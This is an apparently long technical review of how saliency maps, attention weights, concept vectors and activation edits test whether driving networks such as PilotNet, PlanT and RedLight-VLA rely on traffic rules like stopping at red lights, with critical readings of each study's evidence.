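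## What have saliency checks shown about driving models?

The first saliency studies of driving models examined networks that had learned only by imitating people and had not been given any rules to check. The studies are still useful because some of them changed the highlighted parts of the image and measured whether the driving changed too.

### PilotNet and the shift test

NVIDIA built PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, so that engineers would not have to foresee and program every driving rule. It learned from images paired with a human driver's steering, and it outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius. Road tests showed that PilotNet could keep its lane, but they did not show which parts of the image it used. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple saliency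 method for identifying those parts.

PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which each output a stack of grids, and three more layers that turn the last stack into a steering command. The saliency method averages each stack into a single grid. It enlarges the fifth layer's grid to the size of the fourth layer's and multiplies the two cell by cell. It then enlarges the product, multiplies it by the third layer's grid, and continues until the result is as large as the image. A region scores above zero only if it has some activity in all five layers.

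The resulting maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, and on a road without markings they highlighted the cars parked along its edge. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained none.

However, the calculation never uses the steering command or the three layers that produce it. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would make PilotNet steer uselessly but leave its maps unchanged. The maps show where the convolutional layers respond, which is closer to showing what the network represents than what it relies on to steer.

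Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet's saliency maps by changing the images. They marked every pixel that scored above a threshold, enlarged the marked regions by 30 pixels, and shifted these regions sideways while leaving the background in place. They also shifted the background alone and, separately, the whole image. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was almost as large when they shifted the marked regions as when they shifted the whole image, and much smaller when they shifted only the background.

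The shift test is evidence that PilotNet relies on the highlighted regions, because it measures PilotNet's output and could have contradicted the saliency maps. The evidence would be stronger with a control that shifted randomly chosen regions of the same total area, since moving a large part of any road image might change the steering. The test also shifts all the highlighted regions together, so it can't show that PilotNet relies on any particular one, such as the construction vehicle.

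Shifting objects in the image is a suitable test for lane keeping, because the correct steering depends on where the lane lines are. To test a red-light rule, an engineer would need to change the light's colour, since moving it a few pixels to the left should change nothing. How to interpret a saliency map also depends on what the network controls. In one example, the map did not highlight a line of a pedestrian crossing, and Bojarski and colleagues count this as correctly ignoring something irrelevant. That is reasonable for a network that only steers, but if the network also controlled the brakes, the same map could be a sign that it had not learned to stop at crossings.

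### Filtering attention by its effect

The same year, Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted regions one at a time in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network also predicts steering. It divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and gives each cell an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's visual features by that cell's weight before using them.

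A cell with a high attention weight may still have no effect on the steering. Kim and Canny compare attention to peripheral vision, which lets a driver notice something before looking at it directly. Their network might give a high weight to bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers might then ignore the bushes.

To remove spurious regions from the attention map, the researchers drew 500 random points, with more points where attention was higher, and grouped nearby points into clusters. They then blacked out each cluster in turn and measured how much worse the network predicted the human driver's steering. The final map includes only the clusters that affected the prediction. On two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the clusters were spurious, so an engineer who trusted the unfiltered map would have been wrong about most of the highlighted regions.

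These percentages depend on how large an effect has to be to count. Blacking out one region at a time can also miss redundant cues, like the red light and the stationary car in the earlier Shapley example. If either the left or the right lane line is enough to steer by, the filter could remove both. The filter also measures accuracy, so it could discard a region even if blacking it out changes the steering, as long as the steering doesn't become less accurate.

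Kim and Canny's results do not cover stopping. Their network controls only the steering, most of the video shows motorway driving, and they excluded every frame in which the car was moving slower than 1 m/s.

### From pixels to objects

Traffic rules are about objects, such as lights, signs and pedestrians, but a heatmap over pixels may not match any of them. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, notes that attention over pixels produces shapeless blobs, whereas scores for the boxes around detected objects are easy to read. Those scores may still not be faithful to a camera-based network, which computes its output from pixels and may not divide the scene into the same objects as a person would.

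Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University measured both in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They trained three networks on 500 two-frame video clips to predict whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They then compared three pixel methods with an object method, which covers each object in turn (such as a vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light) and records how much the predictions change.

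To measure faithfulness, they covered the parts of the image that each method ranked highest and compared the new predictions with the original ones. They repeated this for covered areas of up to 60% of the image and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A lower figure means that the predictions changed more, so the method had found parts that mattered more:

| Network | Object method | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
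|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The object method did best on all three networks, but the comparison favours it because both the method and the faithfulness test cover objects and observe how the predictions change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Given that advantage, the narrow gap between the object method and integrated gradients on the first two networks is perhaps the more informative result.

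Five licensed drivers also preferred the object maps, giving them average ratings between 3.5 and 4.2 out of 5, depending on the network, compared with 2.7 to 3.4 for the pixel maps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that covering a large object tends to change the predictions more, and that large objects are often close to the car and therefore important. This tendency could be a problem for a traffic-light rule, because a distant light is small but important. The object method also can't score anything outside its list of objects, such as a building that a network has learned to associate with a junction.

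Covering a traffic light tests whether a network relies on the light's presence, but not whether it relies on its colour. *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that might separate the two. It uses BlobGAN, an image generator that learns from unlabelled images to represent a scene as a set of ellipses. Each ellipse has a position, size, shape and angle, and a list of numbers that describes its appearance. Changing the numbers in this list can turn a traffic light from green to red.

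The driving network receives the image that BlobGAN generates from the ellipses, so the method can trace a decision back through the image to the ellipses. The researchers give each ellipse a label such as "traffic light" or "car" by checking which objects in a labelled image change when the ellipse changes, and they add directions such as "front" and "left" by hand. An engineer then gets a score for the traffic light instead of a heatmap to interpret.

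Shi and colleagues calculate the scores using Aumann-Shapley values, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Integrated gradients does the same along a straight line. They found that the choice of path considerably affected accuracy on driving images, which they attribute to approximations in the calculation. But the path can matter even when the calculation is exact. When a rule requires two conditions, as in "go if green and no pedestrian", a path that changes one condition first gives all the credit to the other. Shi and colleagues choose a path that keeps each meaningful region of the image intact, and report that their method outperformed earlier ones.

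The generator may be more useful than the attributions for checking a rule. An engineer could use it to produce the same junction with a red light and with a green light, then compare the network's decisions to test directly whether it relies on colour. The result would apply to the generated images, so the engineer would first have to check that the network treats them like the camera images they imitate. Shi and colleagues' method explains existing models and does not inject a rule into them.

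### Planners that take objects as input

Some planners receive a list of objects instead of an image. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) built one such planner, *PlanT*, which learned in the CARLA simulator by imitating a rule-based expert driver. Its input gives the speed, position, orientation and size of each nearby vehicle, along with the next segments of the route. A transformer processes the list, and the planner outputs four points along the car's future path.

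Renz and colleagues explained the plans of PlanT, a transformer planner, by adding up each vehicle's attention weights across all layers. To test whether the vehicle with the most attention mattered most, they let the expert drive while seeing only that vehicle. If PlanT had picked the wrong vehicle, the expert would crash into another one. The expert achieved 96.8% of its normal driving score with the vehicles PlanT picked, compared with 29.1% when it could see only the closest vehicle.

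This shows that PlanT's attention was usually high on the vehicle that the *expert* needed to avoid, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on that vehicle. A planner whose attention was always on the right vehicle but whose later layers didn't use it would get the same score.

The comparison with a second planner, PlanCNN, illustrates the problem. Renz and colleagues ranked vehicles for PlanCNN by removing each one from its input and measuring how much the plan changed, which directly tests reliance. The expert scored only 82.8% with these vehicles, possibly because PlanCNN relied on the wrong ones and the removal test correctly identified them. In that case, an accurate explanation would have received a low score because the planner was worse.

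PlanT's attention scores also can't show whether it responds to red lights. The planner receives the state of the next relevant light, red or green, as a single value that enters the calculation after the transformer has finished. An engineer who didn't know this might conclude from the attention scores that PlanT ignored traffic lights, even if it stopped at every red one. Changing that value and comparing the two plans would show directly whether PlanT relies on it.

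Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran the removal test on the planner's successor, PlanT 2.0. They took more than 80,000 scenes from simulated traffic, removed each object in turn, and recalculated the plan. They measured each object's relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δd / 1.5 m)

where Δv is the change in planned speed and Δd is the average distance between the old and new paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. In an invented example, removing a van raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, so R is 1.5 and the van is relevant. Removing a cyclist raises the speed by 1 m/s and moves the path by 1.2 m, which gives 0.8, so the cyclist is not.

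The thresholds are this high because PlanT 2.0's plan depends slightly on the order of the objects in its input list. The researchers shuffled the lists and set the thresholds so that 99% of the resulting changes fell below them. As a result, a real change of 1.9 m/s (almost 7 km/h) in the planned speed counts as noise unless the path also changes enough.

They compared relevance with three ways of combining attention weights. For each, they ranked the objects by attention and looked for the first one with at least β times the attention of the next. They classified that object and all those above it as important. These are the results for the method that Renz and colleagues had used:

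| Scenario | Relevant objects found, one in scene | Relevant objects found, two in scene | Selected objects that were relevant, one selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns of figures use β = 1.1 and the last uses β = 2.0, the values that gave the best results for each measure. Even with these values, about half of the selected objects at junctions, and almost three-quarters on straight roads, did not change the plan by more than the threshold. In one scene, attention was highest on a car ahead that was leaving the junction, while a vehicle about to cross the planned path went undetected. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 emphasizes the car ahead because it was trained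 to imitate an expert that adjusts its speed to the object in front.

A result of about 48% for scenes with two relevant objects may reflect the selection rule as much as the attention weights. With β = 1.1, the selection stops after the first object unless the top two have almost equal attention, and selecting only one of two relevant objects gives 50% at best.

The low precision is harder to dismiss, and it changes how to interpret the earlier 96.8%. A high attention score may identify the vehicle a good driver would watch, but it is weak evidence that the planner's decision depends on that vehicle. For planners of this kind, engineers have little reason to use attention as a substitute for removing vehicles and rerunning the planner. One run of the original PlanT takes about 11 milliseconds, so removing each of 20 vehicles in turn would take about a fifth of a second.

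### Training a driving agent on human gaze

In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did inject human knowledge, though it concerned where drivers look and not a traffic rule. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator while a headset recorded their gaze, which produced 1.2 million frames. The researchers trained one network to predict this gaze and then used its predictions to guide a second network, which learned to control the throttle and brake by reinforcement learning. Its loss was

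L = L_RL + 0.05·L_gaze + 0.1·L_TTC

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_gaze measures the difference between the agent's attention and the predicted gaze, and L_TTC is the error in an auxiliary prediction of time to collision. The gaze term applied only during the first 500 training steps. After that, the agent's attention could change freely.

The guided agent drove better in a town not used in training. It completed 65% of left turns across oncoming traffic without a collision, compared with 33% for an agent with the same architecture but no gaze term. Both had completed 71% in the training town, so the gaze term seems to have helped the agent generalize. When following another car in a new town, the guided agent succeeded 62% of the time and the other agent 18%, but results varied widely between the five training runs.

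In four further scenarios, parked or passing vehicles hid a pedestrian or another car. Here the researchers also replaced the predicted gaze with random maps, and with class activation maps, an automatic saliency method related to Grad-CAM:

| Hidden hazard | Human gaze | Class activation maps | Random maps | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, visible earlier | 66% | 63% | 23% | 21% |
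| Pedestrian, hidden until the last moment | 72% | 63% | 43% | 59% |
| Vehicle at a junction | 84% | 83% | 72% | 75% |
| Vehicle visible through gaps | 79% | 77% | 65% | 70% |

The agent mostly did worse with random maps than with no guidance, so the content of the guidance mattered. But the automatic maps worked almost as well as human gaze in three scenarios. The benefit may come from directing the agent towards relevant objects early in training, which doesn't necessarily require data from human drivers.

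The evidence that the finished agent relies on what people look at is indirect. The correlation between the agent's attention and the predicted gaze was 0.25 with guidance and 0.18 without it in the left-turn scenario, and 0.43 and 0.24 in the car-following scenario. Training had rewarded this similarity, so the circularity problem applies, although it is less severe because the similarity persisted after training stopped using the gaze term. Eighty survey participants ranked videos of the guided agent as easier to understand, which shows that the explanations were convincing but not that they were faithful.

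Zhuang and colleagues conclude from the attention maps that the guided agent bases its left turn on the oncoming car, while the unguided agent bases its turn on the pavement. They cite the unguided agent's drop from 71% to 33% in the new town as support. The drop suggests that the unguided agent had learned to use something specific to the training town, much as in causal confusion. It doesn't show that this was the pavement, or that the guided agent uses the oncoming car.

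None of the main experiments removes the object the agent attends to, even though this would have been fairly easy. The agent's input is a simplified image in which every pixel has a label such as "car" or "road". Changing the oncoming car's pixels to "road" in all three input frames should make a sound agent start its turn earlier. If the agent waited just as long, its attention to the car would be misleading.

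### Injected traffic rules

None of these seven studies built a traffic rule into a model and then used saliency to check whether the model relied on it. The strongest results on reliance come from the studies of PilotNet and PlanT 2.0, models that learned by imitation. *AEGIS* includes a model with injected knowledge and a control model without it, but its main results are about driving success and how closely attention matches gaze.

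Developers have injected traffic rules into VLAs such as RedLight-VLA and the Highway Code model of Dagda and colleagues, but the results described so far measure only compliance. Many VLAs also write rationales, which might mention the red light, but a rationale is another output of the model and needs its own test.

RedLight-VLA would suit the missing experiment because its developers trained versions with and without the additional traffic-light outputs. An engineer could apply the procedure described earlier to both versions, first comparing their saliency maps at junctions with and without a queue, then repainting the light green. If planned braking fell more in the version with the additional outputs, that would be evidence that training with them had increased the model's reliance on the light's colour.

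## Can the check be made on concepts inside the model?

A pedestrian detector, which draws boxes around the people in a camera image, should follow the rule that limbs belong to a person. If it doesn't, it may miss someone standing behind a parked car with only an arm and a leg visible. A saliency map is poorly suited to checking this rule because it scores pixels, while the rule is about arms, legs and people. The detector also has an output for "person" but none for "arm".

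An engineer would rather ask a question like "Did the 'human' concept matter?", which comes from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Researchers try to answer such questions by looking for the concept in the network's activations.

### Concept vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by giving examples, such as pictures of striped objects for "striped", along with random pictures for contrast. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to distinguish them using the activations of one layer. The concept vector v is the direction in which the classifier's confidence in "striped" rises fastest. The classifier is a linear probe, so this step shows only whether the network represents the concept.

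The next step measures how sensitive the output is to the concept:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations for image x, h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the output, and v has length 1. A saliency map based on gradients uses the derivative for each pixel, while S is the derivative for the whole concept. The TCAV score is the share of images in a set X for which S is positive:

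TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

In an invented example, a driving network outputs the planned braking and has a layer with only two activations, where the vector for "red light" is (0.6, 0.8). In one frame, the gradient of the braking is (0.5, 1.0), so S = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and a small step towards "red light" would make the network brake harder. In another frame, the gradient is (−1.0, 0.5), so S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If S is positive in 90 of 100 frames, the TCAV score is 0.9. Unlike a saliency map, this score describes a whole set of frames.

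Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered to an image classifier's score for fire engines and "striped" to its score for zebras. They also tested TCAV in a case where they knew approximately how much a concept mattered. TCAV's results closely tracked the concept's importance, but people could not determine it from saliency maps.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector can pass it and still represent the wrong concept. If most of the example pictures of red lights also contain a queue, the vector may partly encode "queue". If the contrasting pictures contain no traffic lights, it may encode "traffic light" rather than "red".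 Comparing pictures of the same junctions with red lights and with green lights would give a better vector, a version of what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept vector.

The score also counts only signs, so a network whose braking barely responds to "red light" can still score 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a variant that averages S instead. It also describes adversarial attacks on concept-based tools, so a developer might be able to obtain a favourable result on purpose. S can also saturate, like the gradients in a saliency map, because it predicts only the effect of a very small step towards the concept. An engineer has to make the whole change to find out what happens when a red light becomes green.

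### Checking a rule between concepts

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used concepts to check the limb rule on two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Nobody had injected the rule into either of them. Both had learned from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the check did not alter them. It has five steps:

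1. **Attach concept outputs.** A small linear model reads the activations of one layer and gives each position in the image a confidence between 0 and 1 that it shows, for example, an arm. The researchers trained such models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, with labels derived from the joints and facial points marked in COCO.
2. **Calibrate them.** If a model gives many pixels a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them should really be arm. The researchers adjusted the confidences by estimating how uncertain the weights of each small model were. This brought a slight but consistent improvement.
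3. **Write the rule as a truth function.** Let a be the confidence that a pixel shows any body part and b the confidence of the detected person box that covers it. In one of the three fuzzy logics they tried, the truth of "if this is a body part, it belongs to a person" is 1 − a + ab.
4. **Score each pixel.** The alarm value is one minus the truth, or a(1 − b).
5. **Raise an alarm for the image.** The check averages the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test images, and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

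The same logic combines the body parts. If the confidence is 0.8 for "arm" and 0.5 for "wrist", then a = 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. These invented pixels show what the rule detects:

| Pixel | Body part (a) | Person (b) | Truth of the rule | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm of a detected pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Arm of a missed pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.810 |
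| Torso of a missed pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Empty road | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

The torso causes no alarm because "torso" is not one of the five concepts. A network in training could satisfy the truth function by lowering *a*, but this detector does not train on the result, so it cannot learn that shortcut.

The share of errors found depends on the alarm threshold. For EfficientDet D1, with one threshold, the check caught at least 98% of the images in which the detector had missed a large enough part of a person, and at least 60% of the alarms were correct. With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the check was guaranteed to catch only about 10% of those images.

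The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm on every image would catch all the faulty ones. The share of correct alarms would then equal the share of faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues give that share as 27.7%, but this seems to be the figure for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet D1, their best score on a measure that strongly favours catching every fault is 0.993, which an alarm on every image would achieve if about 58% of the images were faulty. If so, 60% correct alarms is hardly better than raising an alarm on every image. Ranking images by their alarm value also gave modest results. A random faulty image ranked above a random sound one with a probability of 0.70 for EfficientDet D1 and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 0.5. The check was better at locating errors within images, with corresponding figures of about 0.85 and 0.83 for single pixels. The strict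 threshold is probably more useful, because an alarm then nearly always points to a real miss.

They also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find boxes that contain no person. Such boxes were rare, at 0.03% for EfficientDet D1 and 1.6% for Mask R-CNN. In the settings they report, the share of alarms that were correct and the share of errors that were found were never both above about 25% at any threshold.

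Errors in the small concept models, rather than in the detector, may also cause an alarm. The concept models' masks overlapped the labelled regions by only 14% (ankles) to 34% (eyes) in EfficientDet D1, and by 18% (wrists) to 44% (eyes) in Mask R-CNN. Still, the images with the worst rule scores revealed recognisable faults in both detectors. EfficientDet D1 missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person visually split the body into separate parts.

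When the alarm is correct, the detector's activations encoded an arm, but it did not output "person". A saliency map could not have shown this, since there is no "person" output to explain. A detector that passes may still not rely on limbs. It could find people by their faces while its activations also encode their arms, and it would pass on every photograph in which the face is visible. The check reveals this lack of reliance only in images where the activations and the output disagree.

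### RedLight-VLA's rule tokens

RedLight-VLA has its concept outputs built in, in the three extra slots described earlier. One slot is for the light and two are for the stop line. They come before the positions from which the trajectory decoder, the part that produces the path, takes its information. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues compared three versions with the same backbone and training data:

| Measure | Without slots | With slots | With slots and reweighting |
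|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoots the stop line at red | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Stops falsely at green | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |
| Average position error over 3 s, scenes with a light or stop line | 0.274 m | 0.255 m | 0.247 m |
| Average position error over 3 s, other scenes | 0.268 m | 0.252 m | 0.241 m |
| Agreement on whether there is a light | – | 95.3% | 95.2% |
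| Agreement on its colour | – | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The last two rows show that the slots represent the light. "Agreement" here means agreement with the perception software that supplied the training labels, including its mistakes. The 95.3% also needs the earlier correction for common answers. A light that matters to the car appears in about 38% of frames, and always answering "no light" would be right at least 61% of the time, so the corrected score is at most about 0.88. There is no matching figure for the version without slots. That model may already have represented the light's colour just as well elsewhere, which a linear probe on its activations could reveal.

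It is much less clear that the slots affect the trajectory. The full version reduced the position error by 9.9% in scenes with a light or stop line and by 10.1% in the others. With the slots alone, the reductions were 6.9% and 6.0%. If the decoder had improved by reading the colour of the light, the gains should have been concentrated in scenes with lights. A plausible explanation is that learning to predict lights and stop lines also changed weights that the whole model shares, which improved its processing of every scene.

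Overshoots at red lights are a more direct test of the rule, and they fell by half a percentage point. But false stops at green lights rose by slightly more, as would be expected if the model had become more cautious in general. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues call this a conservative bias, and they report no margins of error for either figure. They also note that agreement with the labels does not measure "causal use by the trajectory decoder".

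A model can represent information without using it. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made sets of CARLA images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained linear probes on the activations of six small vision-language models and also asked each model about the images. In some cases a probe could recover the correct answer from the activations, but the model still answered wrongly. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, where the probe cannot recover the information either. The probes could reliably detect that an object was present, but not which way it was facing. Their accuracy also fell quickly with distance, which is a concern for traffic lights. The models answered questions and did not drive, so the study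 doesn't show how often a trajectory decoder fails to use information represented in a rule slot.

### Changing the concept inside the model

The missing experiment is to change the state of the light inside the model and see whether the trajectory changes. For RedLight-VLA, an engineer could take a frame with a red light, repaint the lamp green, and record the activations of the light's slot in both versions. The engineer would then rerun the red frame with the slot's activations from the green version, leaving everything else unchanged.

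Suppose the model plans to brake at 3.0 m/s² for the red frame and 0.2 m/s² for the green one. If it brakes at 1.6 m/s² for the red frame with the "green" slot, the slot accounts for half of the difference. If it still brakes at 3.0 m/s², the decoder does not use the slot, though it may rely on the light's colour through the image tokens. As controls, the engineer could insert the slot's activations from a different red light, which should change little, or make a random edit of the same size.

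To cover every route, the engineer would have to edit the concept wherever it occurs. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes such an edit, which replaces concept A with concept B in all tokens. In symbols, it amounts to

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

where h holds the activations of one token, and v_A and v_B are concept vectors of length 1. In a small invented case with v_red = (1, 0, 0), v_green = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 0.5, 2), the edited activations are (0, 3.5, 2). The "red" component has moved to "green", and the rest is unchanged. The study measures how often the model then responds as if B were in the image.

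A successful edit can still mislead, because it may simply push later layers towards a certain output instead of writing a new state that the model goes on to use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) draws this distinction and tests it in language models trained to track a state that changes according to known rules. The researchers changed the internal representation of one state without changing the visible text. The models then applied the next operation to the edited state, and the answer changed correctly when the researchers chose a different operation. The researchers caution that not every edit that changes behaviour works this way.

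The traffic-light version of this test would use scenes where "green" should have different consequences. At an empty junction, changing the internal state from red to green should make the car drive on. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the same edit should leave the car stationary. If the car drives on in both scenes, the edit has probably just increased the planned speed, and the vector stands for "go" rather than "green".

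Researchers have made similar edits in robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds groups of neurons associated with concepts such as "fast", "up" and "careful", and notes that finding them does not prove they cause the robot's behaviour. It then changes the activity of these neurons while the robot is running. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) combines such edits with changes to the inputs of navigation models.

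Editing a concept is simplest in a model whose decision depends only on named concepts, like the one that recognised architectural styles from 14 building elements. In a driving model of this type, an engineer could change "red light" from 1 to 0 and see which action the model then chooses. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues chose not to route the trajectory through a layer of named concepts because doing so reduces accuracy on the main task. Such a layer would also not rule out reasoning shortcuts.

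### Edits in two driving planners

Most driving models have neither named concepts nor reserved slots. To find something to edit, two recent studies used sparse autoencoders. A layer typically mixes many properties in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions, or features:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)),  x̂ = W_dec z

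The first matrix computes a strength for every feature, TopK keeps the k largest, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The second matrix rebuilds the activations from the strengths that remain. The training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the missing experiment. Its planner learned by imitation from Waymo's driving recordings. The planner takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, proposes 50 trajectories and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. An autoencoder with 384 features represents the planner's final internal state, a vector of 384 numbers, using at most 24 of those features at a time.

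The researchers first changed the images and kept the other inputs fixed. An image-editing model turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians. In one example, changing the lights from green to red strongly affected a small set of features, and the planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop. This is direct evidence that the planner relied on the lights in that scene, as long as the editor changed nothing else. The editor sometimes made other changes, and in one failed edit it deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

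Gagvani and colleagues then strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much the planned braking changed. If a feature carries the information that the light is red, it should become stronger when the light in the image turns red, and strengthening it should make the planner brake. Across red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between them was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The researchers describe the agreement as moderate and acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

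The weak result may reflect the method more than the planner. The state of a light may be spread over several features, so that changing one has little effect. The researchers also strengthened each feature in the scenes where it was already most active, which may not have been junctions with traffic lights. Replacing all 384 numbers with those from the red-light image would not help, because everything the planner takes from the image passes through this one vector, and the swap would just reproduce the red-light trajectory. A more informative test would change only the features that respond to lights in many scenes, and change them together at new junctions.

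Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a planner that does have a built-in traffic-light rule. GTRS scores each candidate trajectory separately on criteria including progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights, and uses these scores to choose a trajectory. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the scores. To measure a feature's influence, they replaced its strength with its dataset average and recorded how much each score changed.

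Features that were active when a car was ahead influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner learned this from the data, where a car close in front often means there is a junction or a traffic light. This resembles the network that brakes for the queue and not for the light, except that the evidence here comes from an edit inside the model. The experiment covers only the car-ahead features, so it doesn't show whether the score depends more on them or on the light. The label "car ahead" is also based mainly on the images that activate a feature most. Some of these features may respond to junctions instead, which Motzkus and Bernhard could test by removing the car from the image.

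They point out that GTRS gives a trajectory the highest traffic-light score whenever there is no violation, including when there is no traffic light. A high score therefore reflects the absence of a violation, and attribution methods handle absences badly, as with the empty crossing earlier. They suggest that future planners predict violations instead, so that a strong output would correspond to something visible in the scene.

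In a final experiment, they switched off three features that seemed to lower several scores. The planner's overall NAVSIM benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The car stayed within the drivable area more often (0.875 instead of 0.746) but made less progress (0.538 instead of 0.638). Compliance with traffic lights was already 0.9987 before the edit and was 0.9989 after it, so this benchmark left almost no room for improvement. An edit aimed at the traffic-light rule would need to be tested at junctions where the light alone determines whether the car should stop.

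## When does a saliency check give the wrong verdict?

A saliency check can pass a network that ignores the rule or fail one that follows it. For the red-light rule, a wrong pass could lead engineers to approve a car that brakes only for the queue of cars ahead. A wrong fail is less dangerous, but engineers might discard a good network, or retrain it with an explanation loss until its saliency maps look right, which can make the maps less faithful to how the network makes its decisions.

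### Maps that hardly depend on the network

If a saliency method highlights traffic lights regardless of what the network has learned, every network will pass the check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests to detect such methods. The first is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. The network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explains what it had learned should change a great deal. The researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and also one at a time.

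For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because randomising the weights hardly changed their maps. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map.

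In one example using integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline input, so shapes in the image show through even when the gradients are random. With a black baseline, for example, a lit traffic light differs from the baseline much more than a dark road does. A check that uses absolute values could therefore pass a network with random weights.

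The researchers also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. A traffic light has sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight it too.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Later researchers agreed that a saliency map should depend on the network but questioned whether these tests measure that fairly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that guided backpropagation may have failed these tests because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map might reasonably highlight it for both a trained and a random network.

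They built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, some images showed a rectangle or circle as well as a digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but the design suits rule checking. An engineer could use the same junction to compare a network that must stop for the light with one that must stop for the queue.

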